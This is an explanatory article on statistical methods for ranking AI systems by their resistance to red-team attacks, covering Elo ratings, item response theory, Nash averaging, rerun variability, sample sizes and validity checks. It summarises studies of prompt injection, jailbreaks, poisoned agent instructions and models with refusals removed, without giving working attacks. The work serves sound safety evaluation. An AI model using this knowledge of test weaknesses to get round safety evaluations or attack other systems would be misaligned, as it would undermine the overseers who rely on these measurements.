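When an automated judge supplies the results, the order of the ratings is more reliable than the distances between them. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had eight language models judge pairs of chatbot answers. The resulting rankings agreed well with the human ranking (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98), but the ratings were off by an average of 28 to 63 Elo points, depending on the judge. The automated judges overestimated the distance between strong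 and weak models. Replacing each win or loss with a probability based on the judge's scores reduced the average error to 18 points. These judges assessed answer quality, so the errors could be larger or smaller for judging breaks.

### Rating the goals and the attacks too

Attackers who choose easy goals will look skilled, and the systems they attack will look weak. In 2024 the research group LMSYS launched a public game that corrects for this. In LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena*, a player tries to make a model say a particular bad word. Its "Extended Elo" gives separate ratings to the player, the model and the prompt, which sets the target word:

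log-odds of a win for the player = player − model − prompt

For example, a player rated 1 who faces a model rated 1.5 has an even chance with an easy word rated −0.5. With a hard word rated 1, the chance drops to 18%.

Ordinary Elo could treat every combination of model and word as a separate opponent. With 20 models and 50 words, that would require 1,000 ratings, and many opponents would have played too few games to rate. Extended Elo rates each model and each word separately, so it needs only 70 ratings, plus one for each player. But it assumes that if one word is harder to extract than another from one model, it is harder by the same amount for every model. The published formula also counts a forfeit as a win for the player. If the software does the same, models lose points whenever players give up.

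When AI models both attack and defend, each needs two ratings. *The Token Games* (2026), in which models set puzzles for each other, rates puzzle-setting and solving separately for this reason.

*Item response theory*, which test designers developed for exams, also takes into account that some attacks separate strong systems from weak ones better than others. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, applies it to red teaming with this formula:

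chance of resisting = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the system's strength and *b* is the attack's difficulty, the strength at which a system resists half the time. The *discrimination*, *a*, measures how sharply the attack separates systems near that point. For example, against an attack with *b* = 0 and *a* = 0.5, systems with strengths of −0.5 and 0.5 resist 44% and 56% of the time, so its results are weak evidence of which system is stronger. Against an attack with the same difficulty but *a* = 2.5, they resist 22% and 78% of the time.

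*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) applied the method in four fields where the true difficulties were known and recovered the exact order of difficulty in each. In cybersecurity, attacks by state-backed hackers had the highest discrimination, and port scanning, a routine search for open connections, had the lowest. A list made up mostly of such routine attacks would hardly separate good systems, even if it were long.

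The method needs a lot of data because each attack has two unknowns to estimate, its difficulty and its discrimination. If four assistants each face an attack once, the organisers have only four yes-or-no results for estimating both, which is far too few. They first have to calibrate the attacks on a larger group of systems.

After that, new systems don't all have to face the same attacks. Testers can start with a moderate attack, then keep choosing the one whose difficulty is closest to the system's estimated strength. Stanford AIMS Lab says these adaptive tests can match the precision of a fixed test with a third to a half as many attacks. But the calibration goes out of date, like any stored list of attacks.

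Item response theory also assumes that, once a system's strength is known, its result on one attack doesn't help predict its result on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that the assumption can fail even for a model that remembers nothing between questions, because two questions may depend on the same additional skill. For instance, a system that resists one role-play attack will probably resist another. Near-duplicate attacks violate the assumption most clearly, and they also distort simple averages.

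### When the same attack appears several times

Suppose testers have two attacks, X and Y, and someone adds two reworded copies of Y that work exactly as well as the original.

| Attacks | ASR on A | ASR on B | More resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 30% | A |
| Y | 30% | 20% | B |
| Average of one X and one Y | 20% | 25% | A |
| Average of one X and three copies of Y | 25% | 22.5% | B |

The copies reverse the ranking without adding information about the systems. This can easily happen in practice. One entrant in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena submitted 63 near-copies.

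Elo ratings also depend on which players are in the pool. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three players in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Once the pool contains ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

#### Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) proposed Nash averaging, a method that copies of an attack or system can't distort. It treats the table of results as a game between two imaginary players. One chooses a mix of attacks to get as many breaks as possible, and the other chooses a mix of systems to get as few as possible. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix. Nash averaging rates each system by its ASR against the equilibrium mix of attacks. If there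 are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly.

In the example, let *q* be the share of X in the mix. A's rate is 10*q* + 30(1 − *q*), and B's is 30*q* + 20(1 − *q*). The second player will pick the system with the lower rate, so the first does best by making the two rates equal. They are equal at *q* = 1/3, where both are 23.3%. With three copies of Y, each copy gets a third of Y's weight, and both ratings stay at 23.3%.

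The copies no longer matter, but A and B now tie. Systems in the equilibrium mix must tie, since otherwise the second player would drop the worse one. A third system with rates of 40% on X and 50% on Y would score 46.7% and come last.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published scores for 20 players, including a human, in 54 Atari video games. The human tied for first place with the best programs. They concluded that some programs had appeared to outperform humans because the set of games favoured programs.

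The method has serious drawbacks for a public ranking. When Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight programs and 54 games, only four games received any weight. After they added a human and a player that moved at random, three of those four dropped out and three others replaced them. A red team could run thousands of attacks and find that a handful decide the ranking, and that adding a new system changes which ones. Balduzzi and colleagues call Nash "a harsh master" and note that the user cannot choose the weights. An organiser who knows that readers try role-play far more often than encoded messages cannot weight the attacks accordingly.

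#### Later alternatives

Real duplicates are rarely exact. If one reworded copy of Y broke A 32% of the time instead of 30%, Nash averaging would move all of Y's weight to that copy. The ratings would barely change in this case, but *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) warns that a method protected against exact copies isn't guaranteed to handle copies that differ slightly. The paper proposes that similar items share their weight according to how similar they are. If X gets half the weight and the three versions of Y share the other half, A is back at 20% and B at 25%. Someone still has to define similarity, which is difficult because two attacks can use the same trick in completely different words.

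Lanctot and colleagues suggest ranking the systems on each task and combining the rankings with a voting rule, so the scores don't have to be on the same scale. Some voting rules protect the result against copies of a system, such as five versions of a model entered by one company. They don't protect it against copies of an attack. In the example, the vote from X goes to A, but the three versions of Y outvote it. Lanctot and colleagues accept this because they want evaluators to be able to give some tasks more weight than others. Voting also ignores margins, so a system can win by being slightly better on five goals and far worse on four.

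*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the protection against exact copies to games with more than two sides, which could be attackers, systems and goals. A related method in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary computers, but collecting that many results can be expensive.

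For most red-team rankings, the best approach is a simpler one in which organisers group the attacks by technique, set each group's weight before the test, and publish the groups and weights. They can then use Nash averaging as a check. If it turns a clear lead into a tie, as it does with A and B, the lead depends on the chosen weights.

### When no single order exists

Even with perfect data, there may be no correct order to find. In this invented example, three systems face three kinds of attack:

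| System | Role-play | Encoded requests | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| C | 30% | 10% | 20% |

System A resists better than B on two of the three kinds of attack, B resists better than C on two, and C resists better than A on two. All three also average 20%, so any order would be arbitrary.

Such cycles also occur in real competitions. Balduzzi and colleagues describe three Go programs, two of them versions of AlphaGo. The first beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat the third in every game, and the third beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings, which give each program a single score, predicted the wrong winner for two of the three pairs.

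AI systems seem to have different weaknesses. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested seven models with three jailbreaks while telling the models to adopt various personalities. The same personality could affect the success rate very differently depending on the model and the jailbreak. Likewise, Nova 2 Lite and Gemini 3 Pro swapped places between Cisco's single-message and conversation tests.

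Organisers can detect this by comparing the rates their rating model predicts with the rates they observed. In the example with experts and novices, A led by a similar amount in both groups, so one number described the lead well. If the novices had found B stronger, the combined rating would have hidden the disagreement between the groups.

The choice is then how to present the results. Suppose the library's four assistants have these invented rates:

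| Assistant | Role-play | Encoded requests | Planted instructions | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2% | 4% | 30% | 12% | 30% |
| Birch | 14% | 15% | 16% | 15% | 16% |
| Cedar | 25% | 28% | 40% | 31% | 40% |
| Dogwood | 5% | 3% | 31% | 13% | 31% |

Alder ranks first by the average and Birch third. The average is the right measure if attackers don't know which kind of attack works best and the weights match how often each kind occurs. If planted instructions made up half of all attacks and the other two kinds a quarter each, Birch would lead with about 15%, against 16.5% for Alder.

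Birch ranks first by worst case. Panfilov and colleagues also rate their targets this way, because one strong attacker is enough to break into an application. This measure suits an operator whose attackers will find the weakest point and keep using it. The worst-case figure can only rise as testers add kinds of attack, and a lucky run with one kind can determine it, so every system has to face the same kinds of attack, with many attempts at each.

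Sorting the assistants into tiers is a weaker claim than ranking them all in order. Cedar is worse than every other assistant on all three kinds, so it belongs in a lower tier however the kinds are weighted. None of the other three assistants beats another on every kind, so they share the upper tier. One of the voting methods that Lanctot and colleagues tested similarly puts systems that beat each other in a circle, like A, B and C above, on the same level. When they applied it to 25 language models and eight tasks, it produced 17 levels, with GPT-4 alone at the top.

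Ranking the systems separately for each threat keeps the most information. Alder is best against role-play, Dogwood against encoded requests and Birch against planted instructions. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) argues that one overall ranking can hide such conflicts between groups of users, and recommends a small portfolio of models that serves every group reasonably well. A library whose assistant reads publishers' catalogues should probably choose Birch, while one whose assistant only answers readers' questions can choose between Alder and Dogwood. Anyone who publishes rankings should therefore put the ones for each threat first, and add an overall ranking only if they also state the weights used to compute it.

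## Checking that the same test would give the same order

A library that chooses Birch because it came first against planted instructions is relying on a single test. If the librarians repeated the test next month with new testers, Alder might come first instead. The *repeatability* of a ranking is how consistently the same test gives the same order. Organisers can measure it by rerunning parts of the test, and they can calculate in advance how large a test has to be for the order to stay the same.

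### Five sources of variation

Two runs of a test can give different results for five reasons, and each needs its own kind of rerun.

| Source of variation | Rerun that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The system picks its words partly at random | Send the same attacks again on the same day |
| Attackers make different choices | Start new campaigns with other attackers, who know nothing about the earlier ones |
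| The goals are a sample | Repeat the procedure with a second set of goals, chosen in the same way |
| The judge is inconsistent | Have the same judge grade the stored replies again, then a different judge |
| The company silently updates a hosted system | Send the same attacks weeks later, and include a downloaded model that can't have changed |

A rerun should change only one thing at a time, so that a new order has a single explanation. Grading stored replies again is cheap, but new campaigns by experts cost as much as the old ones, so organisers may want to repeat the campaigns only for systems that are close together in the ranking.

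Testers sometimes try to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the system always picks the most likely word. But according to Anthropic's documentation, its models' replies are not fully deterministic even at that setting.

### What reruns have found

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) reran an entire test in *V3AST-Bench*. They gave 11 models 212 coding tasks that each contained a trap, such as a planted request to leak credentials, and used software to check whether each run caused harm. Each model ran in up to five agent harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, and attempted every task four times in each. The share of runs that caused harm varied very little across the four repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the model.

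Feng and colleagues compared the rankings from each pair of repetitions using Spearman's rank correlation. The published rates imply values close to 1 (perfect agreement). Only two pairs of adjacent systems are close enough to swap places often: Claude Opus 4.6 (51.1%) with GPT-5.6 Sol (52.0%), and Qwen3.7-Max (59.0%) with GPT-5.5 (59.9%). Each pair would swap in roughly one repetition in five. The correlation would still be 0.98 if both pairs swapped, so a buyer choosing between two adjacent systems can infer little from a high correlation.

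The repetitions also used the same tasks, so they don't show how much the order depends on which tasks the researchers chose. Qwen3.8-Max came first with 16.6%, and Claude Opus 4.8 was second with 19.1%. Repetition alone moved Qwen's rate by about half a point. Based on the published counts, a fresh sample of tasks would probably move it by one to two points or slightly more, so the 2.5-point lead is less secure than the four repetitions make it look.

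A rerun also has to count breaks the same way. When Feng and colleagues counted a task as broken if any of the four attempts caused harm, GPT-5.5 moved ahead of Qwen3.7-Max, with 67.4% of tasks broken against 73.8%.

In a smaller study, *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found more variation. They tested whether poisoned instructions and files could mislead agents whose users had asked for something harmless. They ran one agent, GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness, three times on the same 60 cases. Attacks succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 cases, an average of 43.9% with a standard deviation of 3.8 points.

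The first two totals are equal, but there were large changes within individual areas of risk. In one of the six areas, breaks rose from two out of ten to six, and in another they fell from four to one. Jin and colleagues treat the results for their finest categories, which have two cases each, as descriptions of patterns rather than precise rankings. Rankings for each threat need the same caution, because each uses only part of the data.

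The full benchmark has 155 cases and compares nine combinations of model and harness. If variation between reruns shrinks in the usual way as cases are added, two combinations need to be six or seven points apart for their order to be reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code is far ahead of the rest, at 15.5%. Five others are between 41.8% and 50.3%, and most of their order could change in a rerun.

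In another case the order did change. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model and several retrained versions of it on 200 harmful requests. The models always chose the most likely next word, and the researchers ran the evaluation twice with the same recorded settings. One retrained version gave unsafe replies 3.0 percentage points more often than the original in one run and 5.5 percentage points less often in the other. With one reply per request, these differences are six and 11 requests.

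Latif and colleagues then collected eight replies to each request and averaged them. The difference shrank to 0.2 points (95% interval −1.9 to +1.6), so they could not detect a difference on which to rank the versions. In another comparison, the order stayed the same. One version was safer than its rival by 7.0 and 2.5 points in the two evaluations, and by 3.8 points (interval 1.6 to 6.1) with eight replies per request.

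#### Attackers vary too

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) measured the reliability of attackers rather than defenders. Four AI models each attacked an identical, deliberately vulnerable server 100 times. The target was ordinary software, not an AI system, so any variation came from the attackers.

| Attacker | Full successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 |
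| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 |

GPT-4o-mini used 98 different strategies in its 100 runs. If organisers ran it once against each of two equally weak systems, about half the time it would break one but not the other, and they would rank one system above its equal. According to a survey that Erdem cites, earlier studies of AI attackers typically ran each model between one and ten times. Even 100 runs leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%.

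Claude's result is also a warning about missing data. An outage at Anthropic cut 39 of its runs short, and an earlier draft of the paper counted the failed calls as refusals. Claude succeeded in all 61 runs that the outage didn't interrupt, so it may have been the most reliable attacker of the four instead of the second. (It also ran at a higher temperature than the others, because of an oversight.)

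Counting missing answers as safe can make a target look more resistant than it is. Latif and colleagues found that VibeThinker-3B reached a final answer on only 63.8% of the requests in one test, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Treating the missing answers as safe would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7%. Organisers should therefore log errors and unfinished replies separately and repeat those attempts where they can.

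### How many attempts a comparison needs

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per system. With 400 prompts, the size of the HarmBench test set, the power is only 18.7%, so the test would miss this twofold difference more than four times out of five.

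The number comes from a standard formula:

n = z² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the true rates, and z² depends on how often the organisers are willing to be wrong. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, z² is about 6.18 if they test only whether one particular system is better. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the rest of the formula comes to 595, so the requirement is about 3,679. In a ranking, nobody knows beforehand which system is more resistant, so the test has to allow for both directions. This raises z² to 7.85 and the requirement to about 4,670.

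| True rates | Attempts needed per system |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 80 |
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1% and 0.9% | 148,000 |

In each of the first five rows, one system breaks twice as often as the other, but the number of attempts needed to show this rises nearly sixtyfold as breaks become rarer. Using stronger attackers is therefore often more effective than making more attempts. If a better red team raised both rates from around 1% to between 10% and 20%, and the weaker system still broke twice as often, 200 attempts would be enough.

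Comparing many systems can also produce false differences. Thirteen systems form 78 pairs. If all 13 were equally resistant and the organisers accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm for each pair, about four pairs would appear to differ by chance. A stricter threshold for each pair avoids this but requires more attempts.

The formula also gives the number of replies that people must label to check a judge. Distinguishing a false positive rate of 1% on one system from 3% on another takes about 770 labelled harmless replies from each. The share of real breaks that the judge misses is harder to measure. If it is around 15%, estimating it to within five points takes about 200 real breaks per system, which a resistant system may never produce.

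### When attempts resemble each other

These numbers assume that attempts are independent. In practice, attempts come in clusters, such as 20 attempts at the same goal or 50 rewordings of one trick. If the first attempt in a cluster works, the others probably will too, so each additional one adds less information than a new kind of attempt would.

The *design effect* measures this loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

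Here m is the average number of attempts in a cluster, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a cluster are. At ρ = 0, attempts in the same cluster are no more alike than any others, and at ρ = 1 they all have the same result. The *effective sample size* is the number of attempts divided by the design effect. In an example from Kaur, clusters of 25 with ρ = 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so 1,000 attempts give about as much information as 290 independent ones.

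Clustering weakens even the first ranking of the library's assistants, in which Alder broke in 3% of 200 attempts and Birch in 9%. If all the attempts were independent, the margin of error on that 6-point difference would be 4.6 points, and Alder's lead would exceed it. But the attempts on each assistant were grouped into ten goals, with 20 attempts at each. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9 and the effective sample size is 69. The margin grows to 7.9 points, so the test can't show which of the two is more resistant. The librarians might recover some precision by comparing the assistants goal by goal, since all of them faced the same ten.

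Organisers also have to state whether they counted prompts or replies. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which found harmful replies to four of 328 prompts. The testers drew five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the report doesn't give how many were harmful. Readers can calculate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts will produce at least one harmful reply in five, but not how often a user will receive a harmful reply.

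#### A campaign is one trial

According to Kaur, an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, has run only one trial. The messages aren't independent, because one good idea or one wrong assumption can affect all of them. A second trial has to start from the beginning, with another attacker or another random seed and no shared notes. Kaur thinks counting each message as a trial is the most likely way to misuse such statistics in the evaluator's favour.

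With twelve testers, the library gave each assistant twelve trials, no matter how many messages the testers sent. Adding messages to a campaign may make the attack stronger, but testing whether the result would repeat requires more campaigns.

#### An illustration from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Entrants in the Arena made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, or about 20,900 per model if they divided them evenly. The table shows 95% margins for five of the models. The margins in the third column assume that every attempt was independent. Those in the fourth assume that each model faced 145 entrants who made about 144 attempts each, and that ρ was 0.05. These assumptions are illustrative, since nobody has published the real value of ρ.

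| Model | ASR (share of attempts) | Margin if attempts are independent | Margin with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | ±0.1 | ±0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | ±0.1 | ±0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | ±0.2 | ±0.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | ±0.3 | ±0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | ±0.4 | ±1.1 |

If the attempts were independent, all five models would have distinct places. With clustering, the design effect is about 8, and Sonnet and Haiku can't be separated because they differ by 0.3 points with a margin of about 0.6. They would remain tied even if the within-cluster correlation ρ were only 0.01. Opus is ahead of Sonnet by 0.5 points with a margin of 0.47, which is too close to rely on when the published rates are rounded.

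The true margins may be wider, because the 50 most active entrants made about 88% of the attempts. If 50 people had made 88% of the attempts on each model, the design effect at the same ρ would be about 17, and Opus and Sonnet would be tied as well. The gaps between Haiku, Kimi and Gemini are large enough to remain under all these assumptions.

### Systems that never broke

The rule of dividing three by the number of attempts also applies here. If 1,500 independent attacks on a system all fail, the true attack success rate is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence.

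Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both withstood all 1,500 attacks in FAR.AI's test, so they are tied. The upper bound of 0.2% on their attack success rate is slightly too low, because an expert chose 500 of the attacks. The 1,000 random attacks alone give a bound of 0.3%, which applies only to attacks from the catalogue they were drawn from.

A tie in which neither system breaks isn't evidence that the two are equally resistant. If one breaks on average once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in 10,000, there is still about a 19% chance that neither breaks in 1,500 independent attempts on each.

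A system with no breaks doesn't necessarily deserve to rank above one with a few. If two systems are equally weak and face the same number of trials, each break is equally likely to fall on either one. Five breaks would all fall on the same system about 6% of the time, and six about 3%. So if one system has no breaks, the other needs at least six for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, whether the test had 1,500 trials or 15,000.

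#### How much a clean result can prove

For a fixed testing budget, Kaur's *evidential ceiling* is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses, such as "this system is risky" and "this system is acceptable".

Suppose a risky system gives harmful replies to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%, and the system being tested is equally likely to be either. If 520 prompts then produce no harmful replies, the chance that the system is the risky one falls from 50% to about 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers that chance only to 44%, because even the risky system would usually produce no harmful replies.

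The rarer the harm, the more prompts it takes to shift the odds tenfold:

| Harm rate of the risky system | Prompts without a break needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|
| 1% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 460,514 |

In each row, the acceptable system's rate is half the risky one's. With at most 100,000 prompts, a perfect score can't halve the odds that a system is the risky one if the risky system's rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that evidence about such rare harms has to come from something other than a longer list of prompts. These figures depend on assumed harm rates, since reliable published estimates are scarce, but the broad contrast between common and rare harms doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

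Clean results are still useful evidence. With 520 prompts and harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is evidence about 1.4 times as strong as a single harmful reply. For harm rates below about 0.13%, a single harmful reply is the stronger evidence.

#### Why a clean result needs a positive control

Even a few trials by skilled attackers can be very informative, but only if the attackers succeed much more often against weak systems than against strong ones. Kaur illustrates this with invented values. Suppose a red team's campaign has a 90% chance of breaking a risky system and a 10% chance of breaking an acceptable one. If one campaign fails, the odds that the system is risky fall by a factor of nine. Achieving the same reduction with a fixed list would take about 4,400 prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would break an acceptable system 85% of the time, a single failure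 lowers the odds by only a third, so a high attack success rate does not by itself make a red team's failures informative.

To find out how often attackers break a weak system, organisers need a *positive control*, a system they already know is breakable. The same red team attacks it under the same conditions, preferably without knowing which system it is. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such systems but that almost none report how often their red teams break them.

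GPT-4o-mini failed to break completely into Erdem's vulnerable server in 44 of 100 runs, so one failure by that attacker against some other server would be weak evidence of security. Lowering the odds of an equally serious weakness tenfold would take three independent failures by GPT-4o-mini, or nine by Qwen2.5-Coder, which failed 75 times against Erdem's server.

The librarians could try the testers on a copy of Alder with its filter switched off, after confirming that the copy reveals endings. If the testers break the copy in nine of ten campaigns, their failure against the real Alder is evidence that it resists attack. If they break it in only two, the real Alder may have survived because the testers were weak. Ten campaigns give only a rough estimate, since nine successes are compatible with a true rate from about 55% to nearly 100%. The copy also shouldn't be too easy to break, because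 a team that can break an assistant with no defences may still miss the subtler weaknesses of a well-defended one.

### Putting intervals around ranks

Margins on the rates don't directly tell readers how far a system might move in the ranking. Organisers can estimate this with the *bootstrap*, a method that creates many slightly different versions of a test from its own results:

1. Draw attackers at random from the list of those who took part, until the sample is as large as the original. Some people will appear twice or more, others not at all.
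2. Draw the goals in the same way.
3. Keep only the attempts by the chosen attackers at the chosen goals, and count them again for every repeat.
4. Compute the whole ranking from these attempts, with the same method as in the real one.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times and record every system's rank each time.

Drawing whole attackers and whole goals keeps similar attempts together. If organisers drew single attempts instead, they would treat one entrant's 63 near-copies of an attack as 63 separate discoveries, and the intervals would be far too narrow.

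The middle 95% of a system's ranks is its rank interval. For the library's twelve testers and four assistants, and with the variation assumed there, the results would look roughly like this:

| Assistant | Average goals reached | 95% rank interval | Chance of first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwood | 6.5 | 1 to 2 | 79% |
| Alder | 7.5 | 1 to 3 | 20% |
| Birch | 9.5 | 2 to 3 | Under 1% |
| Cedar | 13.5 | 4 | 0% |

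Tiers are simpler to read but can hide some differences between assistants. Putting Dogwood, Alder and Birch in one tier would hide Dogwood's lead over Birch, but splitting them on either side of Alder would separate two assistants that are tied. Organisers can instead use overlapping groups, in which two assistants that share a letter are tied. Dogwood and Alder would share the letter *a*, Alder and Birch would share *b*, and Cedar alone would have *c*.

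Capability tests already use these methods. *AgentVidBench* (2026), a video question-answering test, repeatedly resampled its questions and ranked 14 models each time. The top four models each finished in the top three in 62% to 97% of the resamples, while none of the other ten did so in more than 3.3%. The test therefore separates the leading group from the rest much more reliably than it orders the models within that group.

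*Benchmark^2* (2026) proposes summarising a whole ranking with one stability score, the average agreement between the rankings from 100 resamples. Agreement is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The paper counts a score above 0.7 as high. At 0.7, two resamples would on average put 15% of pairs in opposite orders, so readers need the intervals as well.

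Resampling can't correct an unfair ranking. If experts concentrated on Alder, resamples will also tend to contain more expert attacks on Alder, and the intervals will form around the wrong order. Step 4 therefore has to include the correction for attackers' skill. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated the ability of AI agents separately from the conditions they ran under, because raw scores also reflect how favourable those conditions were. On nine benchmarks, correlations between the published and estimated ranks ranged from 0.44 to 0.82.

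The bootstrap also fails for a system that never broke. It has zero breaks in every resample, so it would seem certain to rank first even if it had faced only ten attempts. Organisers should instead report an upper bound on its break rate, and let it share a place with every system that the test can't distinguish from it.

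## Checking that the ranking measures real resistance to attack

A score has *validity* if it measures what its publisher claims. Rerunning a test can't establish this, however often it is done. If the librarians repeat their test every month, Dogwood could come first each time because its filter blocks any message containing the word "murderer", yet a reader who asks "who did it?" would still get the ending.

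Organisers can check validity by asking whether the test covers the relevant attacks, whether its scores respond to a known difference, whether other measures give a similar order, and whether the ranking predicts failures in use. The last question matters most and is by far the hardest to answer.

### Covering the relevant attacks

The librarians can list every route an attacker could use to reach the assistants, such as the chat window, publishers' catalogues and the library's website, and count the attempts made through each. The counts show whether the test missed any routes, which can happen even in a large test.

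Every public ranking omits something. For example, FAR.AI leaves out adaptive attacks, and Scale AI's FORTRESS uses only single-message attacks. A test can also give attackers too much help. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, entrants saw the whole conversation before the injection and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers usually know less, so the contest's rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in practice. The ranking could also change if some models do much better against attackers who have to guess.

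To measure how closely test prompts resemble real use, Kaur compared HarmBench and AdvBench, a similar list of 520 harmful requests, with 9,089 queries that people had sent to public chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries, with average similarities of 0.18 and 0.057 by wording, and 0.19 and 0.055 by meaning. The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as from real use, so agreement with both wouldn't mean that a test represents real use.

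However, these were ordinary queries, not real attacks. A good list of attacks should look different from everyday conversation, and Kaur says the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from what attackers send. Measuring that difference would require a large public collection of real attacks, and she knows of none. An operator can do a little better by comparing the test messages with hostile messages in its own logs, though this will include only the attacks that somebody noticed.

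### Detecting a known difference

If organisers remove a system's defences, its score should get much worse. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a validity test on this idea in *When No Benchmark Exists*. They had in mind buyers such as a Norwegian public agency, which may have to choose between models even though nobody has published a suitable safety test in Norwegian.

The tool SimpleAudit uses three language models. An auditor questions the model under test over several turns, and a judge then grades the conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. The tested model's safety score is its average grade, rescaled to 0–100. The researchers tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 on eight Norwegian scenarios. They also tested *abliterated* copies, from which someone had removed the internal signal that triggers refusals while leaving the model's other abilities largely intact. They ran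 each combination of models ten times.

The scores separated the normal models from the abliterated ones. With the largest local auditor and judge, a randomly chosen run of a normal model scored higher than a randomly chosen run of its abliterated copy 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the size of the models being compared. With the other reliable combinations of auditor and judge, the normal model scored higher at least 89% of the time.

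Gautam and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in scores was due to the system under test. For each factor, they divided the variation it explained by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. The system mattered most, at 0.52, followed by the auditor at 0.28 and the judge at 0.25. These shares don't have to add up to one, so 0.52 doesn't mean that the system accounted for 52% of all variation.

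The lead was less secure among the normal models alone, at 0.86 for the system, 0.73 for the auditor and 0.69 for the judge. This comparison matters more for most rankings because buyers usually choose between models that all have safety training. Changing the judge mostly moved all the scores up or down together, which preserves the differences between systems, but changing the auditor altered those differences.

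Finally, the researchers checked how quickly the scores stabilized with more runs. For normal models, the score from one run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, and the score from nine runs by only 0.9. This drop is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the nine runs are part of the ten. Leaving out one run moves the average by exactly a ninth of the distance between that run's score and the ten-run average, so any ten scores would show a ninefold drop, and 8.3 / 9 is 0.92. If scores vary roughly normally, a ten-run average for a single scenario would typically be about 2.8 points from the average of a very large number of runs. Averaging over several scenarios reduces this error.

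Gautam and colleagues applied the same checks to Petri, an Anthropic tool that scores conversations on 38 dimensions. The dimension for concerning behaviour passed, but some others failed because they measured something unrelated to safety or rarely registered anything.

Passing this check shows that a score responds to refusal training, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show the score reflects safety in Norwegian public services. They also used only one family of models and eight scenarios. A model with no refusals is also easier to spot than the much smaller differences a ranking has to detect. The librarians could make the check harder by testing Alder with its filter fully on, partly on and off, and seeing whether the scores come out in that order.

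A stronger auditor doesn't always make it easier to tell systems apart. When GPT-5 was the auditor, the normal models' scores bunched so closely near the bottom that the differences between them largely disappeared. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend matching the auditor to the systems under test. This is good advice for ranking systems, but not for a team that wants to find every weakness.

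### Whether public rankings agree

If two rankings measure the same resistance, they should put systems in roughly the same order. Eight models from the top and bottom of Gray Swan's 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge also appear in Scale AI's FORTRESS, which gives each model a risk score from 0 to 100. The table ranks only these eight, with the original results in brackets.

| Model | Rank in the Challenge (ASR, share of attempts) | Rank in FORTRESS (risk score) |
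|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 (1.61%) | 6 (38.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (1.85%) | 1 (13.0) |
| GPT-4o | 3 (2.41%) | 8 (47.2) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4 (2.44%) | 5 (30.4) |
| o3 | 5 (2.50%) | 2 (16.0) |
| o1 | 6 (2.56%) | 3 (19.4) |
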